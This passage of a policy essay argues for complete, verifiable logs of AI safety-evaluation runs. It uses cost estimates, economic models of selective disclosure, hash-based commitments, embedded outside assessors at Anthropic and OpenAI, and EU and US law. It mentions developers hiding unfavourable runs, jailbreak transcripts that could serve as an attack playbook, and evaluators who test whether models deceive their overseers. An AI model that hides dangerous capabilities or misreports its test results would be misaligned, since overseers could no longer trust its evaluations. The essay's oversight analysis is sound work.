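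A confirmatory run by an outside tester can provide the missing protection for a claim about such a rate. This works less well for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the developer's engineers once got the model to break into a network and hid the run, a less skilled outside tester might fail to reproduce the result. Auditors would then have to find the hidden run in the computing records or hear about it from one of the engineers.

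## What complete recording costs and whether it would discourage testing

Developers must pay for staff time and storage to keep a complete record, and the amount depends mainly on whether software or people fill in the entries. Keeping the record could also change how much a developer tests, and that effect is harder to estimate.

### Storage and staff time

Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 runs for one model, as in the earlier comparison with medicine. Each run gives an AI agent 200 tasks, each task produces 100,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $1. At four bytes per token, the complete transcripts fill 800 gigabytes. Suppose also that storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month and staff time costs $150 an hour, including overheads.

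| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the runs | 10,000 runs × 20 million tokens | $200,000 |
| Storing every transcript for ten years | 800 GB × 120 months | $2,400 |
| Setting up automatic logging | 500 hours, once | $75,000 |
| Explaining 5% of the runs by hand | 500 runs × 30 minutes | $37,500 |
| Explaining every run by hand | 10,000 runs × 15 minutes | $375,000 |

Storage costs about 1% as much as the runs. That share stays the same for longer tasks because both costs rise with the number of tokens. It would be higher if the software saved the whole conversation again at every step, which could make the log of a 100-step task about 50 times larger.

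Writing an explanation would cost $37.50 per run, almost twice the $20 cost of the run itself. Software can fill in the entry for most runs, so people need to explain only the ones they stopped, invalidated or left out of a published result. If those make up 5% of the total, the whole record costs about $115,000, mostly for setting up the software. A small developer could avoid much of that cost by using existing software such as Inspect.

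Medicine gives a rough idea of the staff a register needs. Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues surveyed American academic institutions in 2023 and received 162 replies (*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, 2025). The median institution had 0.5 full-time-equivalent staff supporting trial registration and reporting, up from 0.08 in a survey six years earlier. Part of that rise may reflect who replied, since every major cancer centre answered the 2023 survey but many other institutions did not.

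| Trial records held by the institution | Median support staff (full-time equivalents) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 500 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| More than 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

These figures exclude the time of researchers, who often enter the data themselves. Support staff entered results on the researchers' behalf at fewer than half of the institutions. Even so, one or two people can support more than a thousand trial records, each of which takes far more work than a log entry for an AI run. Hiring support staff seems to help. Keyes and colleagues cite the Medical University of South Carolina, which reported a 98% increase in compliance within a year of measures that included appointing a full-time administrator.

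A large AI company could easily afford costs on this scale. Fear of what the record might contain would give it a stronger reason to cut back on testing.

### Why silence might be enough

Economists have a standard argument that buyers can get honest disclosure without any compulsory record. Suppose ten developers know their models' harmful-output rates, which are 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and each can prove its own. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5%. The five developers with rates of 1% to 5% therefore gain by publishing. Buyers can then work out that the remaining five average 8%, so the developers at 6% and 7% publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has no reason to publish, and buyers can infer that its rate is 10%.

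The argument requires buyers to know that every developer has a result. If some developers have not tested, or have other reasons for secrecy, buyers cannot distinguish them from a developer withholding a bad result. Kao (2022) found that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish trial results, partly to avoid helping their rivals. The 813 Chinese models without safety disclosures also suggest that AI buyers do not penalize developers much for silence.

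Publishing a good result proves less when buyers cannot tell how many tests came before it. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, modelled a company that tests in private, looks at each result before deciding whether to continue, and shows a regulator only the results it likes. In one of their examples, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each test gives the right answer seven times out of eight. Their formulas then determine how much the regulator should believe after seeing one favourable result:

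| Value of approval to the company, as a multiple of the cost of one test | Failed tests before the company gives up | Chance that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 81% |
| 8 or more | It never gives up | 50% |

In the last row, the favourable result is no evidence that the product is good, because a company with a bad product would also have kept testing until it got one. The regulator can respond by demanding more favourable results, so that a company with a bad product will sometimes give up. If approval is worth 100 times the cost of a test, the regulator would have to demand at least 13 favourable results. If tests are free, no number will be enough. AI developers are close to that case, since their runs cost $20 and their products are worth many millions. This is a further reason to reject Horton's view that cheap experiments need no registration. If the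 regulator could see every test, each favourable result would again count fully as evidence.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about private testing. In Henry's model, a company decides how much research to do before it starts. If outsiders expected five results, the company could secretly produce six and drop the worst. Outsiders anticipate this and expect more results, up to the point where further research would cost the company more than it could gain. The company therefore does extra research and publishes all of it, because outsiders would notice any gap. Henry calls this the cost of proving one's honesty. The company is worse off than if outsiders could observe its research, but the public may benefit from the additional findings, so compulsory disclosure can do harm.

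Felgenhauer and Schulte point out that Henry's result depends on the company being unable to change its plans during testing. AI testers normally see one score before deciding on the next run, so the less optimistic model fits them better. Private testing can still have advantages when testers adapt. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the company choose how informative each test is, and found that the regulator gets better information when testing is private. The company runs a more informative test to convince outsiders that it had no reason to try again.

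### Whether to run one more test

In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) model a drug company's decision whether to run a trial. The trial can show that the drug is good, show that it is bad, or be inconclusive. The company can hide the result but cannot fake it.

The same formulas work for an AI developer that is considering one more safety test. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that its model is safe. The test reveals the truth 80% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. The developer will earn $100 million if buyers are sure that the model is safe, $25 million if they still think the chance is 50%, and nothing if they know that it is dangerous. (In general, it earns $100 million times the square of the probability that buyers have in mind.)

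If disclosure is voluntary and buyers don't treat silence as a sign of a bad result, the developer can hide an unfavorable result without losing earnings. The test has a 40% chance of raising earnings by $75 million, so it is worth 0.4 × 75, or $30 million, before costs. If the developer has to publish the result, there is also a 40% chance of losing the $25 million, which reduces the value of the test to $20 million. The developer would therefore run a test that costs $25 million, mostly through a delayed launch, under voluntary disclosure but not under compulsory disclosure.

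| Rule | How buyers treat a developer that shows no result | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | They assume that it has not tested | $30 million |
| Voluntary disclosure | They suspect a hidden result, bad or inconclusive | $39 million |
| Compulsory list of tests, voluntary results | They suspect a hidden result only if the list contains a test | $17 million |
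| Compulsory list of tests and results | They know whether it has tested | $20 million |
| Voluntary disclosure, with a way to prove that a test was inconclusive | They assume that it failed | $45 million |

In Dahm and colleagues' model, a compulsory list of tests without results discourages testing most. Buyers who see a listed test but no result cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive, so they lower their estimate of the AI's safety from 50% to 17%, and the developer loses money even if the test found nothing. A register that includes results would deter fewer tests. Companies would ignore a voluntary list, because buyers would not know about a failed test that was left off it.

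They preferred the arrangement in the last row because it produces both honest reporting and the strongest reason to test. But it works only if buyers know how much a company stands to gain from testing and how good its tests are, and few buyers of AI systems do. If buyers infer nothing from a company's silence, the arrangement works no better than ordinary voluntary disclosure.

For such buyers, Dahm and colleagues gave qualified support to a compulsory list combined with published results. This policy deters some tests, but mainly of products whose quality is already fairly certain, where they thought society had less to learn. In the AI example, if buyers are 95% sure that the model is safe, the developer would pay up to $7.4 million for a test with voluntary disclosure and up to $3.8 million with compulsory disclosure, so compulsory disclosure would prevent a $5 million test. That loss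 may be serious for AI, because a 5% chance of a severe danger could be well worth investigating.

Most evaluation runs cost far less than any of these amounts, so a developer would still carry them out if it expected even a small gain. It would expect no gain if bad results would cost it more than good results would bring in. For example, a company that can already sell its model at full price would gain little from publishing another good result but could lose a lot from a bad one.

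### Reasons to avoid finding danger

Recording a bad test result could expose the developer to legal costs. If the model later contributed to an accident, the victims could use the registry to argue that the developer had known of the danger. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose a test is worth $20 million to the developer, but a recorded bad result would cost it $50 million in court or in new restrictions. If the chance of a bad result is 40%, the expected cost is also $20 million, so the developer would have no reason to run the test even if it were free.

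Much of this legal exposure already exists, because testing software saves logs that a court could demand. A registry would add a dated explanation of why the developer left a result out, and would make the result harder to delete quietly.

Avoiding the test also has legal risks, since courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have found. A developer that discovers a fault before release can also fix it, a benefit the calculation above omits. If early discovery would save $50 million in accident costs, that would cancel the legal cost of the bad result. The objection is therefore strongest when the developer expects others to bear most of the harm.

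Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, showed that a registry can discourage testing even when a company does not want to release a dangerous product. In that model, the company and the regulator agree when the evidence is strong but disagree when it is mixed, because the regulator is more cautious. Suppose the regulator would approve the product without further tests. If testing were private, the company might test anyway and withdraw the product if it found strong evidence of danger. With a public registry, even a weak warning sign could lead the regulator to refuse a product the company still wants to sell. The company may therefore decide not to test, which under some conditions leaves both sides worse off.

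For example, a test might have a 5% chance of revealing a danger that would persuade everyone and a 25% chance of a mild warning that would worry only the regulator. The company would run the test in public only if avoiding the danger were worth more than five times as much to it as avoiding an unwanted refusal. Herresthal's example starts from a situation like that of AI developers today, most of which can release a model without proving anything to a regulator.

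Some evidence from medicine suggests that compulsory reporting can increase testing. Wang, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, found that the number of new trials rose within a year and stayed higher after the United States extended compulsory reporting from trials of approved products to trials of unapproved ones. This was apparently because companies learned from one another's failures. But the increase came from trials of existing drugs, not new ones, so some companies may still have avoided riskier research. AI developers would learn from one another in this way only if they could read one another's results.

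### What would keep developers testing

Required minimum tests have the clearest support in these models. A registry discourages testing partly because it lets a developer prove that it has not tested its model. That proof does not help the developer if a regulator treats an untested model as one that has failed. In the example, the developer would pay up to $45 million for the test under this rule, even though it had to publish the result. It would pay the same amount if every buyer were fully sceptical, but the rule does not depend on what buyers know.

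A developer could still meet the requirement with a weak test. Dahm and colleagues treat the quality of a trial as fixed, though they acknowledge that a company would partly control it. A developer with more to lose than to gain would choose the least revealing test allowed, so the rule should specify the tools, the token budget and the effort spent on elicitation. However, no list of required tests can cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

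A fine for not testing would also encourage developers to test. The developer that values the compulsory test at $20 million would pay $25 million for it if skipping it led to a fine of more than $5 million. The regulator would have to say which tests the developer should have run, so it would need a list of minimum tests anyway.

Legal protection for exploratory runs has weaker support, because none of these papers models it directly. In the example, a promise not to use the result in court or as grounds for new restrictions would remove the $50 million cost and make the test worth $20 million again, but the developer could still lose sales. If the protection also let the developer hide the result from everyone, the test would be worth $30 million, but selective reporting would return. The best argument for some protection comes from Herresthal's model, in which a company that can test in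 private may withdraw a dangerous product. A reasonable compromise would protect only runs that staff labelled exploratory before starting them, and would still require the developer to report any serious danger it confirmed.

Large fines for hiding results could make the problem worse if testing remained optional. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models an agency that looks for dangers itself and, when it finds one, checks whether the company already knew. The less likely the agency is to find a danger, the larger the fine must be to deter companies from hiding results. With the figures used above, it would have to be about $249 million if the agency finds 10% of dangers and $44 million if it finds half. The American fine for unreported trials has risen with inflation to $14,724 per study per day, according to Keyes and colleagues, which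 is still only about $5.4 million a year.

Better inspection also gives companies less reason to test their products, because when a good inspector finds nothing, buyers gain confidence at no cost to the company. In the example, raising the agency's detection rate from 10% to 50% reduces what an honest developer would pay for its own test from $19 million to $13 million. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best fine may be lower than the maximum possible. Requiring tests would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer avoid fines for hiding bad results by not testing.

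## Who may see the records

An inspector can check a model report against the test log only if the developer grants access to the log. Developers have some good reasons to refuse, because a complete log contains material that could help attackers or competitors. But refusing would also hide any selective reporting of favourable runs.

### What a full record would reveal

Successful attacks are the most dangerous part of a log. If testers get a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious, the transcript contains both the prompt that worked and the answer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED Canada, the government department that houses Canada's AI safety institute, warns that publishing everything about such tests would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Test datasets can be hazardous even without a model's answers, since some pair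 questions with correct instructions for making weapons or attacking computers. The guidance advises evaluators to explain how they built and checked such a dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and to share the real one only with vetted people who need it.

Publishing a test's questions can also spoil the test. Companies train models on text from the internet, so later models may learn the published questions. A model could then refuse the 200 harmful requests in a well-known test and still comply with similar ones. ISED Canada proposes that evaluators keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the private and published questions. They would probably have to withhold a large share, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Outsiders also need unseen questions for a confirmatory run, which is the best available check, and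 a registry that published every prompt would leave them none.

Sharing a test log is a commercial risk because the log describes how a company works. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company cannot publish. A competitor could infer some of both from the number and dates of the checkpoints in the log. The log would also reveal unreleased models.

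However, basic facts, such as how many runs there were and which one the developer reported, are usually enough to detect selective reporting. Even these can reveal sensitive information. If a list showed one run of one attack and then forty of another, an attacker might guess which was working.

### Four levels of access

A developer could open its records to nobody, to an inspector, to the public in outline, or to the public in full.

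| Access | What it protects | What outsiders still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Internal retention only | Everything | The developer's word about how many runs there were |
| Inspection by a regulator or outside assessor | Hazardous details, test questions and trade secrets, unless the assessor leaks them | The assessor's skill and independence, and that it saw the whole log |
| Public index of the number and type of runs | Prompts, outputs and detailed results | That the entries are accurate and complete |
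| Full publication | Nothing | That the log is complete |

Internal retention is of little use to a reader of the model report, but it preserves the evidence for a later investigation. The other three levels depend on it, because no one can see records that were not kept.

Private inspection suits the parts of a log that would be hazardous to publish. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They suggest that some auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditors would publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. ISED Canada similarly distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as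 governments, and the developer. The developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

A public index lets far more people look for suspicious patterns, including competitors and journalists, who have reasons to be persistent. But they can only ask about the patterns they find, and someone with access to the log has to answer, so the index works best together with inspection.

Full publication makes sense for harmless tests whose questions are already public. It would be reckless for tests of biological or hacking skill.

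### Fixing a secret plan in time

A developer can prove that a plan existed on a certain day without showing it to anyone. It does so by publishing the file's hash, the short code described earlier, which serves as a fingerprint:

1. The developer writes the plan and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It computes the hash and sends it to an outside registry, which publishes it with the date.
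3. After the test, the developer gives the file to an assessor, who computes the hash again and compares the two.

Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a standard method such as SHA-256, so a match shows that the plan is unchanged.

Including a random number in the file before hashing it prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose a developer deposits the hash of a file that contains only the number of harmful outputs out of 200. The file has just 201 possible contents, so an outsider could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched. If the file also contains a random 256-bit number, the outsider would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possibilities for each count.

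A developer can use the same technique to fix the contents of a whole log and later reveal only one entry. Suppose the log has 1,024 entries, each with its own random number. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 512 hashes. After ten rounds of pairing, one hash remains, and the developer publishes it. To prove that a run was in the log, the developer reveals its entry and ten other hashes, one from each round. The other 1,023 entries stay secret. An assessor could also publish the hash of its unredacted report, so that a court that later obtained the report could check that nobody had altered it.

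Secret deposits would make it easier for a developer to hide competing plans for the same test. The registry should therefore link each deposit to a named test and list every deposit, and an assessor should ask to see any that the developer leaves unopened. The assessor would also have to check the log for runs that predate the plan.

### An index entry that exposes selection

Suppose an invented model report states that the released model gave harmful answers to 7 of 200 requests about biological weapons, a rate of 3.5%, and that the limit was 5%. The public index contains this entry:

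| Field | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Refusal of requests about biological weapons, 200 requests per run |
| Model | Released version |
| Runs allowed by the deposited plan | 3 |
| Runs started | 9 |
| Invalidated for a documented fault | 1 |
| Stopped early | 1 |
| Completed and valid | 7 |
| Judge model | Judge A for runs 1–8, judge B for run 9 |
| Cited in the model report | Run 9 |
| Fingerprint of the full log | Deposited the day before release |

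An attacker would learn almost nothing from this entry, because it contains no prompts, answers or scores. But it would show readers of the model report that the developer carried out three times as many runs as it had planned, left six valid results out of its report, and cited the only run that used judge B. Even if every run used the same judge, a model with a true rate of 8% would have a 39% chance of passing at least one of seven independent runs.

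The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as judge A having flagged many harmless answers. An assessor could use judge B to rescore the saved outputs of all seven valid runs, then publish the average for each judge. If the averages were 7.9% with judge A and 6.8% with judge B, the public could tell from those two figures that the model was over the limit either way.

The index could appear on the day of release, so that competitors don't learn of the model in advance. The fingerprint would stop the developer from rewriting the log afterwards. A model used only inside the company would need a separate deadline, such as a year after its first test. Otherwise its entries might never appear, like those for abandoned products in EFSA's register.

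An entry for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability would need different fields, including the token budget, the tools and the number of serious attempts. Readers would also want to know whether any attempt had succeeded, but that information could help an attacker. The developer might have to tell only the assessor about a success until it had fixed the problem.

### What AI companies let outsiders see

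Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their overseers. Evaluators who arrive that late see none of the developer's earlier runs unless the developer provides the records.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like" access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

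#### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a few weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

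METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table works rather like a public index because it shows readers where the gaps are. But readers cannot judge the evidence themselves, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee therefore has to rely on METR, although its members are the kind of trusted readers whom ISED Canada has in mind for more sensitive information.

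Companies had redacted less from earlier METR work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment dealt with the speed of research, and information about that is unusually valuable to competitors. A company might find it harder to justify redacting the number of times it had run a safety test.

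Access to private records has already exposed a difference between a company's public and private accounts. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

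This was not best-of-K selection, and Anthropic chose its wording because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was. They found out because an outside organisation had read both versions and could publish its view of them.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped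 rules of access". OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, starting in early December. Transluce's staff may read selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Reviewers could discover selective reporting in records like these.

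| | Terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Further access | Transluce can ask for more and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. |
| Staff and payment | OpenAI must approve the staff. It covers computing costs but pays no fee. |
| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report before release and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether this meaningfully affected its conclusions. |
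| Internal-only models | Transluce may test at least one but may not publish results about it. |
| Full findings | They go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. |

Transluce could use the transcripts to check whether OpenAI had picked among runs of the evaluations it shared. It could not conclude that it had seen every run, because OpenAI chooses which evaluations to share and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce also may not publish results from internal-only models. If OpenAI had tested several internal versions and released the one with the best score, Transluce might see the worse scores but be unable to publish them. The board committee would receive those scores, so the public would depend on the committee to act.

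Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable when an assessor finds a way around the safeguards. But a count of unreported runs doesn't need a delay, because attackers can't exploit it.

### Weaker claims for secret evidence

In its guidance, ISED Canada asks evaluators to be as open as safety allows and to state the test's purpose, the configuration, the judge's instructions, the margin of error and any conflict of interest. It does not ask them to report the number of runs. A developer could therefore follow the guidance closely and still publish only the best of twenty runs. The recommended margin of error would then make things worse, because it would cover only the chance variation in one run and make a selected result look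 precise.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address secrecy more directly. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make the strength of a safety claim depend on who can examine the evidence:

| Who can examine the evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
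| A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Nobody outside the company | Background information only, not that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

Authors would list every safety claim in their paper, along with the evidence needed to evaluate it and the version of the model they tested. In a hypothetical example, a result on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons would go to the panel, while a result on public prompts would be open to everyone. Authors may mention that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation of incidents, but may not use this to justify releasing the model.

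The panel would have five to seven members from universities and national AI safety institutes. They would serve three-year terms and withdraw from any case involving people they had worked with in the past five years. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that few people are qualified and that some of them have ties to the companies. The panel would review at most five papers a year at first, so it could examine little of the industry's testing.

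One objection is that developers would stop submitting safety papers and publish on their own websites, as they already do with model reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's inability to show its evidence even in confidence. These arguments may persuade a company's researchers, but they give the company no reason to change its model reports. The proposed checklist also does not ask for the number of runs.

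The rule would also work well outside a conference, and a government buyer could adopt it now. If a developer let nobody inspect its log, the buyer would treat a reported rate of 4.5% as the company's statement rather than as evidence that the model met a 5% limit.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The European Union comes closest to requiring a record of all tests. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to keeping a detailed description of the evaluations they carry out under it, including the results. They keep this record for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and the EU's AI Office may ask for it.

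This duty covers evaluations whether or not the developer cites them publicly. But it requires a description of each evaluation rather than a log of every run, so a developer could leave out an abandoned run or an informal pilot by deciding that it was not part of the evaluation. The code also requires the model report sent to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling stops the developer from choosing flattering transcripts, but the developer can still choose which run to sample.

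California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires much less. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention duty covers what a developer removed from a published document, but not an unfavourable run that never reached a draft. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The attorney general enforces the act, but the act gives no official a specific right to request a complete test log.

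The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required developers to record the specific tests and results used in an assessment, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for five years beyond the model's period of use. But it covered only tests that the developer had used, so if a developer ran a test twenty times and used one run, the records could have left out the other nineteen. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version, due to apply from January 2027, appears to replace the duty to keep test records with California's narrower five-year rule for redacted information. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but the act, like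 California's, does not appear to include a specific right for the regulator to see a log of every run.

The EU could extend its rule to repeated and abandoned runs without making anything public. The AI Office would need to define an evaluation record as a log of every run started, and require developers to keep it from the first test. If the Office waited until it doubted a particular model report, the developer might no longer have the logs.
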